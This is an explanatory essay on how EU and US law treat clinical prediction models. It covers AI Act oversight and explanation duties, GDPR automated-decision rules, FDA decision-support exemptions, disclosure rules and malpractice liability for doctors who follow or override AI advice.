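The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, and a clinical prediction model usually falls into this category because of medical device law. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, and an independent body must assess most such software before anyone can sell it. The AI Act classifies AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk.

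Article 14 deals with human control. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for "deployers", such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This takes some explainability, but the Act doesn't specify how much. The system's instructions must state its purpose, accuracy and known risks, but they need to cover ways of explaining its output only "where applicable". An opaque model with good instructions and a working button for dismissing its output could therefore probably comply.

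Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention time, but a nurse with 20 patients and no spare minutes can do little with her authority to override the model. A court might read "support" to include time.

The Act requires only that people be able to catch errors, whether or not they do. A developer could try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a paragraph in the training material, but it's doubtful that this would achieve much. In the respiratory failure experiment, a tick-box warning about what "defers to you" meant did not prevent the extra misses.

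Article 86 gives patients a narrow right to an explanation. Those who are significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system, and who believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The deployer doesn't have to explain the model's internal calculation.

The right also applies only to systems listed in Annex III. These include software for triaging emergency patients but not medical devices in general, which are high-risk under Annex I. A patient to whom a triage tool gave low priority could therefore ask for an explanation under Article 86. Patient C, whose mortality score came from software on a general ward, probably could not, even if the score had influenced a much more serious decision.

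### Which dates now apply

In July 2026, the EU postponed most of these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

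The rest of the Act kept its general start date of 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so patients may already formally have the right to an explanation. But the rules that define a high-risk system are inside that chapter, so patients would have trouble using the right before December 2027.

Many existing models will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if one hospital installs a sepsis model in July 2028, the developer can go on selling the same model to others. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may include those used in many public hospitals. Until then, the exemption gives developers a reason to leave an old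 model unchanged, even though prediction models tend to get worse as patients and treatments change.

The requirements themselves might also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already protects people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. The duplicated duties can then be limited, provided the overall level of protection stays the same. That range includes Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so hospitals would still have to appoint competent overseers even if developers' duties became lighter.

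Two committees of the European Parliament proposed a much bigger exemption for medical devices, which would have moved them to another part of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that the devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it. The final law moved machinery but not medical devices.

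The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise device law, keeps the same idea. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), the Commission could later restore some of the requirements through separate acts, but none has been proposed. In its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the device makers' trade group MedTech Europe welcomed the delay, which it had asked for, and said it sees the revision as the next chance to settle the overlap between the two sets of rules. A hospital planning for 2028 therefore can't be sure that Article 14 will apply directly to its risk scores.

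### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions for decisions that use health data are narrow and require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Where a contract or consent is the basis for an automated decision, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

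Since the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, a hospital can less safely assume that having a doctor sign off on every decision keeps it outside Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a bank then refused a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

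The ruling concerned two separate companies, and the court was worried that splitting the process between them could leave a borrower unprotected. In a hospital, the same organisation usually runs the model and makes the decision, so a court would more likely ask whether the doctor's involvement was real. If staff gave the last intensive care bed to the top patient on the list in 99 of 100 cases, the hospital would struggle to show real involvement. Clinicians who confirm sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluate are clearly not just approving the software's output. An override log could therefore help a hospital show that its clinicians exercise judgement, whether or not the overrides were correct.

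Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court said the agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, which of her data it had used and how. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

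That is a counterfactual explanation, which a developer can produce for an opaque model. So European law doesn't seem to require inherently interpretable models, even where it gives people a right to an explanation. But a counterfactual that satisfies a court may still not help a clinician catch an error. In the meta-analysis of experiments on explanations, counterfactuals had no measurable effect on performance.

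### The American test of independent review

US law treats explainability partly as a way out of regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
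3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Under the fourth condition, the FDA doesn't need to check a product if clinicians can check its reasoning. Otherwise, the developer has to satisfy the agency that the product is safe and effective. This resembles the argument that a well-tested opaque model can be as acceptable as an explainable one.

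The trade rests on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong, but the experiments on explanations give little support for this. The condition also concerns what the software is *meant* to enable, so a developer need not show that clinicians catch its mistakes. An exempt tool could therefore be used without a regulator's review or an effective check by the clinician.

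To make a recommendation reviewable under FDA guidance, the software or its labelling should list the inputs, summarise in plain language how the algorithm works, describe the data and validation results, and flag missing or unusual patient information. This is closer to documentation than to a points score that someone can recalculate, although flagging unusual data could help a doctor spot a mislabelled blood result.

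The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption from device regulation, because people rely more on software when they have no time to consider anything else. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if its calculation is easy to understand. The guidance applied a similarly strict standard to software that gives a risk score for a specific condition, which included a large share of hospital prediction models.

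The FDA loosened this position in January 2026. Under the earlier guidance, it expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Now it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA also relaxed its approach to risk scores, but not to time-critical uses. Patient C's mortality score, which a doctor can take a morning to consider, is therefore more likely to escape regulation than it was in 2022, but a sepsis alarm is not. The FDA could reverse this enforcement policy without a change in the law.

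The distinction makes sense for emergencies, but it is a weaker reason to exempt slower predictions. A doctor with enough time could review the basis of a score, but a hospitalist with 18 patients may spend ten seconds on it.

### Model information in health records software

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, which the US health department finalised in December 2023, covers the information hospitals can get about the models built into their records software. It applies to certified software, which most hospitals use to meet the terms of Medicare's payment programmes. From January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive model with its certified software had to let users see 31 pieces of information about the model, including its intended use, the data used to develop it, how the developer checked it for fairness, and whether anyone had tested it on outside data.

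A hospital could use this information to check whether the model had been tested on patients like its own, though it would not explain an individual prediction, such as why patient C scored 45%. For the first Epic sepsis model, that check would have been more useful than an explanation beside each alert.

In December 2025, the department proposed withdrawing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider plan to reduce the burden on software developers. A hospital should check which version of the rule is in force before it relies on getting the information, or write the disclosures into its contract with the developer. In June 2026, by contrast, the American Medical Association adopted a policy of working towards standards for how decision-support tools cite, evaluate and validate their evidence.

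### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

A doctor who overrides a model must also consider the risk of being sued. The best evidence on how a jury might react comes from mock trials about reading scans rather than predicting outcomes. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist was liable.

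The researchers varied what an AI system had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the figures for the brain bleed.

| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it misses things | about 33% |
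| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so participants judged the same reading more harshly because the AI had contradicted it. In the brain bleed case, the share siding against the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points when the AI contradicted the radiologist and fell by about six when the AI made the same mistake.

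Participants were also less likely to rule against a radiologist who had contradicted the AI if they learned the AI's error rate. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI is always right. The effect could be large for hospital alerts, because so many of them are false. A lawyer defending a doctor who dismissed an alert from the first Epic model could point out that about seven of every eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. Nobody has tested that argument on mock jurors, and real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

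### Why this could discourage good overrides

The mock trials, like real ones, include only overrides that went wrong. A doctor who correctly dismisses a false alarm spares the patient an unnecessary scan, but nobody goes to court over it. Since she faces liability for a wrong override and gets no legal credit for a correct one, it may be safest for her to act on alerts she doesn't believe.

As a rough example, suppose a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. By the earlier rule, dismissing an alert is then better for patients when the risk is below 10%. If the doctor's fear of a lawsuit adds the equivalent of ten more false alarms to a miss, she will treat a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm and dismiss an alert only when the risk is below 5% (1/20).

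If 100 patients each have a 7% risk, dismissing their alerts would cause seven misses, or 63 units of harm to patients. Acting on all of them would cause 93 false alarms, or 93 units. The doctor acts anyway, because the seven misses would feel to her like 133 units, and so she causes 30 units of avoidable harm. Bernstein has the same worry about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans and exams that raise costs and make patients anxious.

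Some fear of being sued might improve clinicians' decisions when they dismiss too many alerts, as in the earlier example with 40 dismissals. But that fear discourages good and bad overrides equally, so clinicians can't learn from it how to tell them apart.

### Reading the scan twice

The same group later tested a way for radiologists to protect themselves. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about the missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care to the patient, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

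The second radiologist looked twice and formed an independent opinion, so the experiment can't show which impressed people. The extra reading may not help patients, since radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment who read each case without the AI first were no more accurate. A hospital could spend radiologists' time on a routine that protects them in court but catches no more bleeds. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the cost of the follow-up tests.

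### Following the AI and following standard care

Under malpractice law, a doctor must act as a reasonably careful colleague would. This test favours standard care, so legal scholars expected doctors to avoid AI advice that departed from it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this expectation on 2,000 US adults, and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. The second study included 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It added the physicians because German courts usually rely on a medical expert whom the judge appoints.

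Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose had harmed her. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
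| Standard | Nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

US adults rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI's advice matched the dose given, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Among German physicians, a match raised the rating more when the dose was nonstandard (0.76 points) than when it was standard (0.24 points, which could be chance). Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice. That doctor had also departed from normal practice, so the low rating isn't purely a penalty for overriding the AI.

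When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, participants found it about equally reasonable to accept or reject the advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI. A doctor who overrides unusual advice in favour of standard care seems fairly safe from liability, but one who departs from standard care because of something she knows about the patient, which may be a broken-leg fact, is more exposed if the software disagreed with her.

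The differences are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers excluded between a third and a half of each group for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. Participants in this study were much more forgiving than the mock jurors, possibly because choosing a dose is unlike missing a bleed that was visible on the scan.

### Who pays when the model is wrong?

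Lawsuits over medical AI still have few precedents. In one that reached the Alabama Supreme Court, a family sued over a patient's death after software was used to screen the patient for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause lets the company use the clinician's right to overrule the software as a defense, even if she lacked the time or information to exercise it.

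Johns Hopkins researchers made a broader version of this complaint in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. Bettelheim quotes them as writing that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. They noted that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology.

Whether the shift is undue depends on how much control the physician had. If she had an hour, a full record and a clear reason to doubt the prediction, blaming her for ignoring that reason seems fair. Blaming her seems much less fair if the hospital required her to use the model and the model used an old diagnosis she couldn't see. The case against treating clinicians as the failsafe also applies to blame, since people can't reliably prevent errors they can't reliably detect.

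*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review from 2025, points out that when nobody can tell why a system gave a false result, it is hard to establish whether the doctor was negligent in relying on the system or the developer was negligent in testing it. Explanations could help assign blame even if they don't improve decisions at the bedside, because lawyers and experts have months to study them.

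The AMA's October 2026 framework splits responsibility for harm from clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets the contract clauses that vendors use to pass on their legal costs (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November, the association called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require a product's use would be responsible for its harmful errors.

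The AMA represents doctors, and its plan would move costs away from them. Much of the plan is still sensible, because developers and hospitals choose the training data, the alert threshold and the staffing, and a doctor on the ward can't change any of these. The required disclosures would also give juries the error rates that made mock jurors more lenient.

A doctor who follows a wrong prediction has clearly used the product "as intended", so the shield would protect her. It is less clear that it would protect a doctor who overrides a correct prediction, because the harm then comes from her decision and not from the product. If the law covered only the first doctor, it would make following the model even safer legally without reducing the penalty for a mistaken override. To avoid discouraging overrides, the shield would also have to protect a doctor who documented a reasonable cause for rejecting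 a prediction, even if she turned out to be wrong.

Some people dispute that doctors need a new law. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are already concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

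The EU has gone further towards making developers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a case is too technical for an injured patient to reasonably prove that the software was defective, a court can presume it was, provided the patient shows that a defect is likely. A developer that sells an opaque model in the EU may then have to explain to a judge how it works, even if no clinician has asked for an explanation.
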